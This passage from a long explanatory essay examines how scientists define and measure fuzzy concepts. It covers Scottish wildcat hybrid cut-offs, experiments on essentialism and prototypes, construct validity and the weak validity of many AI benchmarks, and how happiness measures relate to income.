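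Conservationists chose that number after looking at the scores available at the time. They wanted a rule strict enough to avoid spending money on preserving hybrids, but not so strict that they would lose much of the wildcat's remaining genetic variety and inbreed what was left. The managers of the captive population stopped breeding from cats that failed the genetic test. Field teams trapped and neutered feral cats and obvious hybrids, usually judging by the coat alone for practical reasons.

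So "wildcat" can be defined exactly by naming the markers, the program and the cut-off. The choice of definition matters more here than adding "at 20 °C" did for the rod, because a conservationist who switches from the coat to the genes, or from a cut-off of 17 to one of 14, ends up protecting a different set of animals.

The international rules for naming animals do not settle the matter either. They tie each species name to a *type*, a specimen or set of specimens that serves as its reference, and determine which name to use when a species has several. A type is a little like the metal bar that once defined the metre, but zoologists have no agreed operation for comparing other animals with it. By design, the rules leave zoologists to judge which animals belong to the same species as the type, and their judgements differ. Linnaeus named the domestic cat *Felis catus* in 1758. Senn and colleagues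 treat it as a separate species, but some of the studies they cite use the name *Felis silvestris catus*, which makes it a kind of wildcat.

### Cats that turn out to be robots

The word "cat" may have an exact meaning even if nobody has stated its definition. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone knew about atoms, and fool's gold was not gold even when it deceived everybody. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this with a view called essentialism, which holds that "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people had been calling gold. Chemists have identified that nature as being made of atoms with 79 protons. If "cat" works the same way, biologists can discover what a cat is, and other people can use the word to refer to cats even if they are quite wrong about what a cat is.

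Putnam imagined discovering that all cats are, and always have been, robots controlled from Mars. If "cat" meant a certain kind of mammal by definition, this discovery would show that there had never been any cats. Putnam thought we would instead say that cats exist and that we had been mistaken about them: "not only will we still call them cats, they are cats."

The argument relies on readers sharing this reaction. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) tested whether they do in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, with 28 London students in one experiment and 37 in another. The students read about a pet cat called Tibby. In one story, scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. In another, only Tibby is a robot and all other cats are mammals. The students then marked statements as true or false, including "Cats do exist", "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about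 her being a mammal", and a negative version of each. The results below combine the cat stories with similar ones about tigers, gold, bronze, water, lemons and oaks.

When the whole kind turned out to be something else, nearly 90 per cent of the pairs of answers about whether the kind existed fitted Putnam's view. The students were much less sure whether the individual still belonged to the kind, and 58 per cent of those pairs fitted his view in the first experiment and 76 per cent in the second. Putnam's view implies that if only Tibby turned out to be a robot, she was never a cat. Fewer than half of the pairs fitted that view in either experiment.

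Many students also contradicted themselves, for instance by marking it true both that Tibby was a cat and that she was not. In the first experiment, about a third of the pairs of answers about Tibby and her counterparts were contradictory in each of the two robot stories. In the second, which gave the students some practice and shuffled the stories, this fell to between 15 and 20 per cent, so some of the contradictions were probably due to confusion. But most students in the second experiment said that nobody could consistently give both answers, and those students contradicted themselves about as often as the rest.

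Braisby and colleagues suggest that the students were switching between two readings of "cat". The word can mean the particular creatures we have been feeding and stroking, whatever they may be, or it can mean things with the properties we associate with cats, such as being a furry mammal. The robots are cats on the first reading but not on the second. This seems plausible and would explain why both answers can feel right. Braisby and colleagues accept that no survey could show that essentialism is false, because it is a claim about what exists, not about what people believe. But their results make it harder to defend essentialism by appealing to what everyone would say.

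People do not reliably treat ancestry as decisive either. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes an earlier study in which people read about an animal born to two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra. The others may have thought that a diet could change an animal's inner nature, or they may not have been thinking about species.

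Even if Putnam is right about how the word "cat" works, the definition is only as exact as the nature the word refers to. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and no atom has a fraction of a proton. *Concepts in Human Adults* (Hampton, 2008) opens by contrasting the particles of physics, which a few quantities such as mass and charge define completely, with an everyday world of "people and cats". Two cats never have exactly the same genome unless they are identical twins or clones, and the *Q* values of cats in the Highlands span the whole range from 0 to 1. Even if biologists knew everything about those animals, they would still have to decide which ones to count as wildcats.

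### Resemblance instead of definition

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it was a mistake to assume that the things we call by one name must have something in common. His example was games. Chess and tennis both have winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win anything. Tennis takes physical skill and chess does not, while some card games depend mostly on luck. He compared these overlapping similarities to those in a family, where some members share a nose and others a way of walking, and called them *family resemblances*.

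In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch turned this into a theory that could be tested. She noticed that features come in clusters, so that animals with feathers usually also have wings and fly. People, she proposed, form a *prototype*, an idealised member with all the features in the cluster, and judge other things by how similar they are to it. In Hampton's version, each feature has a weight, and the similarity of a thing to the prototype might be

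*S* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where *f*₁ is 1 if the thing has the first feature and 0 if it does not, *w*₁ is how much that feature matters, and so on. The thing belongs to the category if *S* reaches some threshold. Suppose having cat parents counts for 4, fur for 2, and four legs and a miaow for 1 each, with a threshold of 5. A hairless cat with three legs scores 5 and just gets in. No single feature apart from parentage is essential, and a different choice of weights could make even parentage optional. The Scottish coat score works in much the same way. A cat can lose up to four of the 21 points anywhere on its body and still pass.

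The theory explains why some members of a category seem better examples than others. American students reliably rated robins as more typical birds than ostriches or penguins, and Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, note that the typical birds have more of the characteristic features. Typicality also predicts what people will put in a category. Hampton compared typicality ratings with category judgments for 482 items in 17 categories and found a correlation of about 0.93, after adjusting for differences between the lists. But people counted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality ratings predicted, and tomatoes as fruit more often. People seem to give some weight to a thing's underlying nature as well as its appearance, though a prototype can include hidden features too.

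People can find some examples of a concept more typical than others even when the concept has an exact definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong and her colleagues reported that people rate some odd numbers, such as 3, as better examples than others, such as 447, even though they know that both are equally odd. Similarly, a white-haired woman who bakes cookies seems a more typical grandmother than a 45-year-old executive, but any woman with a grandchild is a grandmother. Because concepts with exact definitions produce the same pattern of ratings as "bird", the ratings for "bird" don't show whether it has an exact definition.

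Hampton concedes that prototypes are the wrong account of concepts with explicit definitions, such as "grandmother" and "prime number", but replies that nobody can define most everyday concepts this way. The objection still means that evidence for a category's fuzzy edges has to come from asking people what belongs in it, not how typical each item is.

### What people disagree about

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit", asked whether the first belonged to the second, and repeated the test about a month later. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers the second time. According to *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, people changed their minds about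 borderline items up to 22 per cent of the time. The same chapter describes a study by Hampton in which people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges, with no obvious gap between members and non-members.

In Hampton's reanalysis of the 1978 data, between 5 and 95 per cent of people had said yes to 324 of the 482 items, or about two-thirds. McCloskey and Glucksberg had deliberately put many doubtful items on their lists to study them, so this proportion doesn't show how common borderline cases are among the things we talk about. Hampton remarks that most objects fall clearly into one class or another.

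McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are *fuzzy sets*, in which membership is a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues instead that a vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot know, so every hybrid in the Highlands either is a wildcat or is not. Other philosophers think that the way people use the word leaves the boundary open, and that for some animals there is no right answer until someone stipulates one. Metrologists have a similar argument over whether a loosely specified quantity has a true value.

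The experiments do not settle which account is right, because people would waver about bookends whether membership came in degrees, had no answer, or had an answer that nobody could find. Anyone who holds that membership comes in degrees must also say what determines the degree. *Q* does not do this by itself. An animal with a *Q* of 0.6 has about 60 per cent wildcat ancestry, but it does not follow that it is 60 per cent true that the animal is a wildcat. In practice the accounts differ less than they seem to, since none of them provides a way to look up where the line is.

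People can also disagree about more than the doubtful cases. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people and asked half of them about animals and the other half about American politicians. Each person in the animal group got 36 questions about one animal, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", and saw every question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not guessing. But two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree.

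Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model is weighted towards a small number of groups and allows for people's inconsistency, so it adds a group only when noise would not explain the differences. With about 100 people for each word, it found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal. The researchers estimated how many more they would find in the whole population with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. They concluded that common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. The chance that two people share a variant ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent, depending on the animal. People were largely unaware of this variation and typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

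"Cat" was not one of the ten animals, though there is no obvious reason why it would be different. It is less clear what the variants are, because Marti and colleagues measured what people associate with finches and did not ask which animals are finches. Two birdwatchers could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same birds in a garden. The number of variants also depends on the questions, and they say that a longer or more detailed set would probably reveal more. The count is therefore better evidence that people's ideas of a finch differ than of how many different ideas there are.

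A second experiment shows the limits of the disagreement more clearly. Another 1,000 people said whether various adjectives applied to the same animals or politicians. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and do not have feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. People can disagree about that and still agree on which animals are seals.

Averages over many people hide most of this variation. Hampton and Passanisi cite work by Lawrence Barsalou in which the correlation between two people's typicality ratings was only 0.3 to 0.6, compared with about 0.8 for the same person on two occasions. But the average rating of a whole group had a reliability above 0.9. A researcher who reports only the average will therefore see a very stable concept that may not match any one person's.

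The lack of a definition hardly matters for ordinary cats. Vets treat cats without first checking that they are cats, and people can label photographs of cats for an image classifier without being given a rule. The genetic test also put all 19 domestic cats that Senn and colleagues sampled around Edinburgh in the domestic group.

How often the vague boundary causes trouble depends mainly on how many animals are near it. *Low rates of hybridization between European wildcats and domestic cats* (Steyer, Tiesmeyer and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than a thousand samples from Germany and Luxembourg and classed only 3.5 per cent of the wildcats as hybrids. In Scotland, *Epidemiology of a Hybrid Swarm* covers 120 free-living cats, none of which met the genetic cut-off for a wildcat. Conservationists in Germany can usually tell which animals to protect, even though "wildcat" is no better defined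 in German than in English.

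## How is a measure of a complex concept built and checked?

Scottish conservationists gave "wildcat" a working definition by scoring features of the coat and choosing a cut-off. Psychologists and political scientists do something similar with concepts such as anxiety and democracy, which they call *constructs*. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from several signs that they can observe. No laboratory keeps a reference standard for anxiety, so researchers also need ways to check a measure without one.

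In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided the measurement of a concept into four levels. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of their scheme to AI systems that generate text or images, because developers now want to measure qualities such as "reasoning" or "safety" in these systems. In this version, the *background concept* is everything people mean by a word, and the *systematised concept* is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces numbers, and the *measurements* are those numbers.

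### From "demeaning" to a number

Suppose a company wants to know how much its chatbot demeans social groups, which is one kind of harmful stereotyping. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what is demeaning. Wallach and colleagues call narrowing this to a definition *systematisation*. The company might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and count text as demeaning if it has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about which sentences that covers, so the company looks for something easier to observe. Researchers often define demeaning text by particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, so the company counts how often these patterns occur. An answer that calls older workers "dead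 wood" and then compares them to a disease scores 2.

A definition like this can easily leave something out. The list does not include common slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it also misses the habit of calling them "inspirational", which contains no insult. Adding up the counts is another choice, and it treats every pattern as equally demeaning. The count is on a ratio scale, but an answer scoring 4 is not necessarily twice as demeaning as one scoring 2.

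The next step, *operationalisation*, turns the definition into a working procedure. The company could pay people to read the answers and mark the patterns. Sociolinguists would be good at spotting them, members of the three groups might notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers (people doing small paid tasks online) would be cheapest but need the most training. All of them would need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to show where these are unclear. Even with a good definition, readers may misunderstand the guidelines, or a software bug may drop one of the patterns from the total. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes a different instrument for much the same definition, a trained classifier that records only whether each pattern is present. It would give the same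 label to an answer that repeats one insult five times and an answer that uses it once.

The last step down is *application*, in which the company uses the instrument on actual answers. Suppose it finds 60 patterns in 1,000 answers. If its staff wrote the questions to provoke insults, the company can learn very little from that figure about ordinary conversations. Interpreting the figure requires knowing which answers it is meant to represent and how the company sampled them. In a fourth process, *interrogation*, the company uses the results to look for faults in the instrument and the definition.

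AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test items with a rule for scoring a system's responses. Both are supposed to measure stereotyping but define it only in general terms, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for example about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Two crowdworkers could therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

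Even concepts that sound technical need a definition. To measure how much a model repeats its training data word for word, someone must decide whether a repeated run must be 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long to count, or 50. AI makes it very easy to produce rival definitions. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, point out that an economist can use a language model to generate many sets of rules for what counts as "economic policy uncertainty" that are all plausible but draw the boundary in slightly different places. The resulting measures may support different conclusions, and the economist cannot use the model to determine which one answers the research question.

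### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account of how to check a measure of a complex concept. They proposed working out what else should be true if the test measures what its author thinks it does, then checking whether it is. They called the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a *nomological network*.

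"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest, and the scores are almost unrelated to career aims or social class. Ambition then no longer looks like a good explanation. The near-zero correlations are as useful here as the strong ones. A correlation can also be too strong. If an item in an intelligence test correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school children,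 we would suspect that it measured little besides age.

Cronbach and Meehl compared this process to how people came to trust thermometers over touch. Psychologists likewise valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test at first because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By the 1950s, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for what had misled the teachers.

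The comparison with temperature seems fair, but the network of laws around temperature is much more precise. Thomson and Joule could use theory to correct an air thermometer by hundredths of a degree, whereas a theory of anxiety predicts only that certain correlations will be positive and others close to zero. Quite different constructs could pass that test. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this, writing that psychologists were still discovering the laws involving anxiety, and so "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is."

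A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. If two tests of the same construct don't correlate, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory behind the prediction. And the method only works among people who accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people and another includes hostility that a person represses, the second can conclude that a test is valid from the same evidence that leads the first to conclude it is not.

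Psychologists have cited this account far more often than they have followed it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few of them use such networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two measures can agree because they share a method. People who like a classmate tend to rate that classmate highly on everything, so ratings of courtesy and honesty will correlate even if the two traits do not. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table. Below is part of their table for a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which the methods were ratings by other pupils and a word-association test. The figures in brackets are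 reliabilities.

| | Courtesy, ratings | Honesty, ratings | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, ratings | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, ratings | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Two measures of the same trait should correlate strongly, which is called *convergent validity*. But the two measures of courtesy correlate only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty only 0.12. Measures of different traits should correlate less strongly (*discriminant validity*), yet the pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate 0.74, almost as much as the reliabilities allow. The pupils' ratings of a child's honesty correlate about as strongly with the child's courtesy score on the word test (0.14) as their ratings of the child's courtesy do (0.13).

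The word test's poor reliability explains part of this, since an unreliable test cannot correlate strongly with anything. The highest correlation to expect between the two measures of courtesy is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48, and the actual correlation is still far below that.

Animals' drives are also hard to measure. In one study, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. Campbell and Fiske thought the evidence they had collected was worse than most psychologists would expect.

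Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that researchers have made little use of this method, partly because its pure form requires them to measure every trait by every method, which is often impossible. The method also produces no single number for validity, and two competent people can interpret the same table differently.

### Leaving something out, letting something in

The psychologist Samuel Messick sorted the ways a measure can fail into two kinds. *Construct underrepresentation* means the measure leaves out part of the construct, as the chatbot company's list left out slurs. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of reasoning whose scores depended heavily on how readily people chose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the question.

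They also showed how to estimate roughly how much of the variation in a test's scores is irrelevant to the concept. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes with variation in the other. Suppose creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then very tentatively at least 36 per cent is relevant. The true relevant share would lie between 36 and 84 per cent, a very wide range compared with the uncertainties in a calibration laboratory.

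Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, find irrelevant variation in a popular way of measuring how novel a document is. A language model turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers treat the distance between two embeddings as novelty. Suppose, generously, that one part of the list, *c*, contains the ideas and the rest, *z*, contains the topic, style and length. The squared distance between documents 1 and 2 is then

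‖*c*₁ − *c*₂‖² + ‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖².

If the ideas differ by 1 unit and everything else differs by 3, the total is 1² + 3² = 10, and nine-tenths of the "novelty" comes from things other than the ideas. Real embeddings mix the two parts, so nobody can simply delete *z*.

Reducing one threat often increases the other. If the chatbot company adds "inspirational" to its list, it will catch more demeaning answers, but it will also count sincere praise for a speech as demeaning.

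### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They object to treating validity as a matter of correlations. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes mercury expand.

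Among primary-school children, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but a tape measure does not measure vocabulary. Testing a proper network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl proposed would reveal this, for instance through a comparison of children of the same age. The tape measure would fail that comparison because learning words does not make anyone taller. Borsboom and his co-authors therefore seem to be right that when people say a test measures something, they usually mean that differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. Their definition does not provide a way to find out whether the attribute exists, which still requires the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl described.

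The causal view also excludes some useful scores. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up points for five signs, including heartbeat and breathing. The signs need not correlate with one another, and no single attribute has to cause them all. The count of demeaning patterns is similar, since the patterns arguably make the text demeaning rather than result from some hidden demeaningness. Wallach and colleagues allow for both cases by requiring that a concept either cause the observable signs or consist of them. It is harder to say whether happiness is a single attribute that causes people's answers or a name for several things added together.

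The causal view is useful for seeing what happens when a test moves to a new kind of subject. Psychologists often write a person's score on item *i* of a questionnaire as

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *ξ* is the trait, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly it affects that item, *α*ᵢ is a constant and *ε*ᵢ is noise. The trait is a *latent variable*, which the model posits to explain the answers but which nobody observes. Scores from two groups are comparable only if the trait is related to the answers in the same way in both, a condition called *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who give human personality tests to language models have no right to assume this. Such tests include items worded in opposite directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and the scorer reverses the second kind. A model that always answers 4 on a scale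 from 1 to 5 therefore gets 4 on the first item and 2 on the second. Its average is 3, which is close to the human average, though the model has paid no attention to the questions.

### How often AI researchers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language model benchmarks published at leading conferences. They narrowed 46,114 papers from between 2018 and 2024 to 445 through a keyword search, screening by a language model and a final selection by 29 experts. For each benchmark, they recorded the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the evidence for its makers' claims. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. Its task is to solve school word problems, and an answer scores only if it matches the correct one exactly.

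Just over 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 48 per cent of those definitions to be contested. Roughly three papers in five therefore had either a contested definition or no definition. About 53 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as pointing out that the tasks came from real life. About 35 per cent compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

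These figures have some definitional uncertainty of their own, because reviewers had to judge whether a definition was "contested". When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. But the errors would have to be very large for the true value of a figure like 16 per cent to be acceptable.

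In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of check that most of those papers lacked. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. The comparison is an incomplete version of Campbell and Fiske's table, with benchmarks in place of tests and models in place of schoolchildren.

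Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite ways. "Reasoning" benchmarks correlated with "knowledge" benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks within each group correlated with one another, so the two labels may not measure different abilities. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

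Accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model. In a typical item, the passage is that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting when a passage lacks the needed information. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

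Some benchmarks matched their labels. Those that test whether a model refuses harmful requests gave clearly different rankings from those that test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, as their designers intended. Desai and colleagues also caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove the benchmarks are invalid, because fairness to women and fairness to older people, for example, might be separate things. A general ability that helps a model with every task could also explain why the ability benchmarks were so hard to tell apart. The results are best read as showing which benchmarks need a closer look.

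### When are two scores comparable?

Even people who do not care what a score means in absolute terms want to use it for comparisons. For example, companies and researchers use *attack success rates* to say that one AI system is safer than another. An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a comparison is sound if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and estimate them validly.

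They compare this with a medical trial, where nobody would call a new drug better because more patients were alive two years after taking it than three years after taking the old one. But studies of AI systems contain similar mistakes. One study may count single attempts, while another makes many attempts at each goal and counts a success if any of them works. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Reports of 5 per cent and 64 per cent could therefore describe the same system, and collecting more data would make both figures more precise without removing the difference between them.

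The two studies may also differ in who or what judges whether an attempt has succeeded. The judge is often another language model. Having everyone use the same rule is not enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that one could define misbehaviour as using the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory would then get the same result, but that result would have nothing to do with safety.

### Prediction without a construct

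A developer might reply that none of this matters as long as the score is useful, and Cronbach and Meehl accepted a version of this point. If applicants' scores on a test with wooden blocks predict who will do the job well, an employer can use them without any theory of what they measure. Similarly, a company choosing a chatbot for its customers could try several models, find out which benchmark best predicts the number of complaints, and ignore the benchmark's name. Dell and Rambachan also concede that when prediction is the only goal, it may not matter that nobody understands how an AI model produces its measurements.

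This seems right, so a benchmark with no evidence of construct validity may still be worth running. But someone has to record the complaints and check that the scores predict them. Many benchmarks lack this kind of evidence too. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10 per cent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 31 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting.

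The employer also knows what the job is, which AI developers often do not. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a counsellor, who often has to predict how a person will behave in situations that nobody has studied. With no correlation to look up, the counsellor has to reason from a general idea of what anxious people do. A developer releasing a model to millions of people, who will use it for untested purposes, is in much the same position. The public also rarely hears a benchmark described as a predictor of complaints. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe how scores on limited tasks become public evidence that a system can "reason" or is "safe". Those are claims about constructs, and a correlation with complaints would not be enough to support them.

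## What do measures of happiness measure?

When researchers say that they measure happiness, they usually mean a state of mind, much as depression is. The word can also mean well-being, and in that sense calling a life happy means judging that it went well for the person who lived it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) explains this second sense with the example of Genghis Khan. Two people can agree about everything he felt and still disagree about whether he had a happy life. One thinks he did because he got what he wanted, while the other thinks that a life of evildoing is a sad one however it feels.

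Ordinary speakers do not seem to separate the two senses. In experiments by Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues, people's moral judgements affected whom they called happy. This is a problem for any survey that uses the word "happy", because some respondents may be reporting how they feel and others whether they approve of how they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that researchers first decide which state of mind they want to measure and then ask about it in less ambiguous words, but philosophers disagree about which state of mind happiness is.

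### Three accounts and their instruments

Hedonists identify happiness with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The measure that best fits this account is *experience sampling*, in which researchers ask people at intervals through the day how they feel at that moment, then average the answers. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) note in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* that this can be expensive and can burden participants. A cheaper substitute is the *day reconstruction method*, in which people list the previous day's activities and say how they felt during each one.

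On the life satisfaction account, being happy means having a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole. The best-known measure of this is the Cantril Ladder. Respondents imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them at the bottom (0) and the best possible at the top (10), and say which step they are on. The polling company Gallup asks this question in more than 140 countries every year, and the *World Happiness Report* uses the answers to rank countries. In other surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, or how far they agree with the five statements about their lives that make up the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

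On the emotional state account, happiness is a person's whole emotional condition, including moods, so its opposite is something like depression or anxiety. Pleasures that don't affect a person's mood, such as the taste of a cracker, don't count. Suppose a deeply distressed woman keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, and she breaks down only in occasional quiet moments. A hedonist might have to call her happy, but on the emotional state account she is not. Researchers usually measure this kind of happiness with an affect questionnaire, on which people report how often or how strongly they have felt angry, worried, happy or sad over some period. The questionnaire fits the account only loosely, because an emotional condition can include aspects that a person does not consciously experience.

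Scores on the ladder can also differ from scores on the other instruments. An artist who suffers a great deal but cares mostly about her work might put herself on step 9, while repeatedly reporting through her phone that she feels miserable. People's standards can also change while their circumstances stay the same. Someone might be highly satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken either time. A cancer patient may become more satisfied than before the diagnosis, out of gratitude for what remains, while believing that life has got worse.

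Many psychologists measure *subjective well-being*, which combines life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular areas of life, and good and bad feelings. This covers most of what people mean by happiness, but to get a single number, researchers must decide how much satisfaction makes up for how much sadness. That decision largely determines the score of, for example, an artist who suffers but is satisfied with life.

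### Are richer people happier?

How strongly income correlates with happiness depends on how happiness is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worldwide survey in which household income correlated 0.44 with people's evaluations of their lives, but only 0.17 with good feelings and −0.09 with bad ones. Squaring the first two correlations shows that income is associated with about 19 per cent of the variation in life evaluation and 3 per cent of the variation in good feelings.

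Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, found a similar contrast in some 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. Life evaluation rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income. Good feelings on the previous day also rose with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. They concluded that "high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness".

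*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. It used experience sampling, with 1.7 million reports from about 33,000 employed Americans, and the line relating well-being to income was as steep above $80,000 as below it. Two measures of feelings now contradicted each other, whereas satisfaction and feelings can differ without contradiction because they are different things.

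Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed to look for an explanation together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), traced much of the conflict to the form of the questions. The Gallup survey asked whether people had experienced certain feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday", and they could answer only yes or no. People with high incomes scored 89 per cent of the maximum for good feelings, which left little room to detect further improvement. The questions were therefore a measure of unhappiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare them to a dementia test that nearly all healthy people pass, which can show how severe someone's dementia is but can't tell a clever person from an average one.

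Killingsworth's participants marked a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", so his data could also show what happened to the happier people. Among the least happy 15 per cent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. In the middle of the happiness range it kept rising at much the same rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. The averages had hidden these differences. The overall effect was small, with median happiness only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the Gallup data, the effect of a fourfold difference in income was less than a third as large as that of a headache.

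Researchers settled this dispute with a finer instrument and a closer look at the data, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that measures of happiness will improve. But these could not settle whether the ladder or the phone is the better guide to happiness, because satisfaction with life, which the ladder measures, is different from the pleasant feelings that people report by phone.

### How steady are the answers?

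Kapteyn and colleagues put the same questions to about 4,000 Americans twice in 2012, on average 27 days apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers measures reliability.

| Question or scale | Correlation between first and second answers |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale, average of five items | 0.79 |
| Satisfaction with life nowadays | 0.74 |
| Present step on the ladder | 0.71 |
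| Happiness yesterday | 0.57 |
| Anxiety yesterday | 0.45 |

The last two figures understate how reliable the measures are, because people feel different on different days and a perfect instrument would record the difference. Feelings may also change over longer periods. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* gives a figure of 0.54 for a questionnaire about four emotions over the past four weeks, repeated four to seven weeks later. The retest cannot show how much of the difference between the two sets of answers came from changes in how people felt and how much from errors in their answers.

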